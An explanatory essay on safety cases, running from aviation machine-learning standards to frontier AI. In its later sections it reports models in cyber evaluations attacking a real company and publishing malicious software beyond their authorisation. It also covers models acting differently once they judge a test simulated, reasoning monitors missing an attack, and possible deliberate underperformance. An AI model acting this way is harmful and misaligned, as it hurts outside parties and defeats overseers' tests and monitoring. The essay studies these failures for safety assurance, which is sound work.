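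Splitting the inputs between channels avoids some of these problems. Damour and colleagues designed a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks handle most situations and a conventional lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. Each channel is solely responsible for its share of the inputs, so the networks must meet the same assurance level as the whole function, even if that is DAL A.

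The lookup table also has to be correct, and a table that covered every situation could do the whole job without the networks. Designers still have a reason to use the networks, which need much less memory and power than such a table. That helps on a small aircraft but does not make it safer.

### Argument patterns and the unfinished standard

Fenn and colleagues recommend a catalogue of designs, a way to assess whether a design suits a given system, and reusable assurance argument patterns to go with the catalogue. Such a pattern could be a GSN diagram with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. They do not draw one, but their conditions for runtime assurance suggest three sub-goals: "The learned function meets DAL C", "The monitor detects every failure of the learned function" and "No failure of the learned function disables the monitor". Each sub-goal would also need a confidence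 argument.

Such a pattern would make these claims harder to forget, but it would not supply the evidence for them. In a safety case for the camera landing system, an honest author would have to mark the detection sub-goal as undeveloped, with a hollow diamond.

Two of the paper's authors belonged to the committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are preparing it jointly. The paper calls the standard AS6983, but its current names are ARP6983 and ED-324. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) explained that the committee wanted regulators to accept the document as a way to comply with their rules.

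According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard's first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not keep learning in service. Developers cannot use it for anything above DAL C. The DAL A wrapper requires a learned function to meet DAL C, so if regulators endorse the standard, engineers may gain an accepted way to meet that condition. They would still have to show that the monitor detects every failure.

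The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is too simple, because a network that is right on 99 per cent of test images passes a 99 per cent threshold even if all its errors occur in low sun. If an aircraft using that network landed towards the west on a clear evening, the network would make one error after another.

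Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments for the committee to address, and in August the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE (2026) reported that panellists at a symposium in April 2026 agreed that ED-324 accommodates the "adaptive" nature of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the draft, which excludes adaptive models. The committee plans a second issue to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

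European regulation is also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and summarises them in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

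EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 already goes further than the industry standard by covering reinforcement learning and what EASA calls Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. If the camera landing system were Level 3, there might be no pilot on board to notice that the aircraft was lined up with a taxiway.

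## Limits of safety cases and their use for advanced AI

Engineers have written safety cases for some sixty years, since Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, but nobody has properly tested whether they make products safer. In February 2021, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reported in *Safety Cases* that they had looked for such research and found very little. All three worked at York, where much of the method comes from, so they were unlikely to be biased against it.

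The main study they found relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They considered accounts of big projects that had used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes. A safety case also costs money that a company could spend on other safety work, such as meeting a detailed industry standard, which some engineers think works better. The claim that a safety case can do no harm is therefore not enough to justify one.

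Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and evidence is hard to gather because companies rarely publish their safety cases and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for a comparison. They propose that researchers watch engineers at work, write down rival explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do (including unflattering ones), and look for observations that favour one over another. For example, researchers often treat the manual labour in a safety case as a weakness and try to automate it, but if the benefit comes from making engineers think hard about their system, automation could remove that benefit. The programme is sensible, but until somebody carries it out, it will remain unclear whether safety cases work.

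### Confirmation bias and late safety cases

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes three related faults, drawn from that review and from the work of Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. If they start after the engineers have finished the design, they can no longer influence it and are under pressure to approve it. Some companies also treat the document itself as the goal.

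Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and changes the order of work instead. The method has six stages. In stage 1, engineers draft one level of the risk argument. In stages 2 to 4, they look for challenges to that level, including ones that might arise later in operation, and address them, adding confidence or operational arguments where necessary. Then they return to stage 1 for the next level. Stage 5 is an independent review, and stage 6 covers updates when the system or its use changes. For an insulin pump, engineers would first propose to structure the argument around three hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection), then look for problems with that plan before going further, while the pump is still easy to change.

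Hawkins distinguishes challenges that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Suppose engineers claim that a pump's valve never sticks. A report of a stuck valve rebuts the claim. Finding out that the engineers tested a different valve undercuts it, because the claim may still be true but the tests no longer support it.

An engineer who wants to finish can still raise weak challenges and dismiss them, so a lot depends on the independent review. The pump example shows how to follow the method, but not whether engineers who follow it find more dangers, which is the kind of question Habli and colleagues want researchers to study.

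### Who decides what is acceptable

In Hawkins's example, the top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe", which a context box defines as reducing every hazard to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British principle, whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that adding a second cut-off to a fleet of morphine pumps would cost £4 million and prevent one death. A GSN diagram can show both figures, but it cannot determine whether £4 million is grossly disproportionate. The patients, who bear the risk, usually do not help write the context box.

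Nicholson and five co-authors address this problem in a conference paper, *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* (Rae, Megone et al., 2015). They hold that engineers have a duty to deal with ethical issues in their work, and that this is particularly hard when engineers have to make and justify decisions about acceptable risk. Contracts complicate this duty because their limits do not always match the limits of ethical responsibility. For example, a consultant hired to check a pump's software might notice that its tubing is unsafe. The paper uses short case studies on safety advice, trade-offs between safety and cost, novel technologies and institutional support.

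One reply is to argue about ethics as openly as about hazards. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable argument for the claim that an AI system is ethically acceptable in a defined context. Such an argument lets the people affected see and dispute the decision, but someone still has to make it.

### Arguing that a model is incapable of harm

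Nicholson appears to have published nothing on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Other researchers began adapting safety cases to these models in 2024, starting with the simplest argument, that a model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the ability.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out this "inability" argument for cyberattacks. They used a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, whose three parts correspond roughly to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and proceeds in three steps:

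1. Describe how the model could cause harm, naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a practice system.
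3. Run the tests and compare the results with what an apprentice can do.

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks and keep improving their instructions until the gains level off. A model might also underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2024. Their diagram includes objections, called "defeaters", such as the possibility that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

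Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this branch goes straight from a claim to evidence with no argument in between. The omission hides a gap, because good monitoring shows that a developer would probably notice a new attack but does not show that the model could not help with one.

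The template is out of date because the developer of a leading model can no longer argue that the model performs below an apprentice at cyber tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, records that models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, in 2025. The institute's earlier *Safety cases at AISI* had already held that arguments from capability were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the time, but that much more capable models might need other arguments.

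Feakins and colleagues also criticise writing the safety case after development is over. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash when tested. In their own GSN example, the developer must show that it controls the risk that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the risk that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The evidence for each comes from development, deployment and the period after release. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to the decision to deploy, so the criticism applies more to relying on the template alone than to the template itself.

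### The BIG argument

A model's abilities are only part of what makes it dangerous. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone has the intention and means to use the explanation. All seven authors are at York, but Nicholson is not among them.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects technical claims to social and engineering ones, and a grounded one keeps to established safety practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards. The GSN diagram brings together four arguments:

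- An ethics argument, based on the pattern by Porter and colleagues
- A safety argument for the whole system, including its human operators
- An argument for any model trained for one purpose, such as spotting pedestrians
- An argument for any general-purpose model, covering its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Vasopressor drugs raise blood pressure, so giving one to a patient whose pressure is already high could be harmful. Doctors make a claim about that risk, and engineers claim that training penalised the model for such recommendations. If the safety case connects the two claims, a doctor who revises the risk estimate can see which part of the training to review.

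This explains where harm comes from better than the inability template does, but it requires much more. A hospital knows what its sepsis system is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the products that customers will build with it, and so cannot write the system argument for those products.

### What developers and governments ask for in 2026

Developers and governments mostly ask for the components of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their voluntary safety frameworks, though they cite the 2024 edition of Anthropic's. Britain's AI Security Institute has treated safety cases as a research topic and planned to sketch them for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It also tests leading models before and after deployment and helps developers strengthen their safeguards,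 according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

The European Union comes closer to requiring safety cases. Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that before releasing or significantly updating such a model, a developer must identify the systemic risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. Developers also have to specify how they intend the model to operate, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes.

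The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not AI systems, so it does not require the system argument in BIG. It also leaves the first judgement about acceptable risk to the company that wants to release the model.

### A worked example: the test environment that was online

The following invented argument applies the 2000 method for shared aircraft computers to a case that Nicholson and his co-authors did not consider, and it does not come from Anthropic either. Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards off, then release the model with them on.

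- **Goal:** "The model is acceptably safe to test and release"
  - **Assumption:** "The test environment has no internet access"
  - **Goal:** "Testing the model harms nobody outside the test"
    - **Solution:** description of the test environment
  - **Goal:** "The model does not attack real systems without permission"
    - **Solution:** records of the cyber tests and a pre-release audit
  - **Goal:** "The released model's safeguards block cyberattacks"
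    - **Solution:** safeguard test report

The assumption matters to the claim that testing harms nobody, and it also affects how reviewers read the test records. The model's task in a capture-the-flag test is to break in, so reviewers will see a break-in as good performance as long as they believe the target is fictional.

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which a similar assumption was false. The prompts told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew the connection was open, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

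In the invented argument, these facts first undercut the claim that testing harms nobody, because the description of the environment was wrong. The break-ins then rebut the claim.

The test records now count against the developer's claim that its model does not attack real companies without permission. They seemed to show the model doing well in an exercise until the discovery that the companies it attacked were real. In July, Anthropic largely attributed the attacks to the model believing its instructions, but it revised that view in September after re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The audit is also weaker evidence now, because Anthropic admits that its own pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

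The claim about safeguards has the best support. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as unreal. The top goal needs all three sub-goals, and even perfect safeguards would not establish it, because the tests ran without safeguards.

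The next step in the 2000 method is to see whether new evidence can restore the old argument. For future tests, the developer can restore the claim that testing harms nobody by closing the connection, checking it and replacing the report, without changing the argument's structure. The claim about attacking real systems is harder to restore. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Given such figures, a developer would have to withdraw the claim and rely more heavily on safeguards. The new argument would not be logically equivalent to the old one, so it would need fresh approval.

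Closing the connection would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### What carries over from aviation

A reviewer should object to an assumption that the authors could easily have tested. "The test environment has no internet access" should have been a goal, supported by a report of attempted connections. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It blames a misunderstanding with its testing partner, and the York group designed its safety contracts in 2003 for such gaps. A contract could have recorded that the partner guaranteed isolation and that Anthropic relied on it. Aviation's habit of reviewing the argument after each change is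 just as useful when a developer changes a model, a test environment or a partner.

Other parts of the method depend on stable designs. Engineers can often confine a change in an aircraft computer to one partition, but retraining a neural network may alter any part of its behaviour. Even an unchanged model may need reassessment. The AI Security Institute showed in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured capability.

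Aircraft also have a defined operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes frontier models as typically deployed widely, with many users interacting with them in open-ended ways. Aircraft parts also cannot detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about drawing real-world conclusions from the 30 per cent figure.

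### The case for writing them anyway

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases will make frontier AI much safer. Sceptics expect them to have little effect on companies, especially irresponsible ones. They also fear false assurance, because a person whose job is to build an argument for safety has a motive to find one. The Nimrod safety case shows that this fear is reasonable.

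But a developer that tests or releases a model without a safety case is still relying on an argument. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely depended on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them. Leaving the argument unwritten doesn't reduce its bias, and it makes the weak points harder for an outsider to find. Anthropic had to review 141,006 test runs to discover the first three incidents. A reviewer with the authority to delay the tests, who had seen the isolation assumption in writing, could have asked for proof of it and held the tests until they received it. That might have prevented all three incidents.
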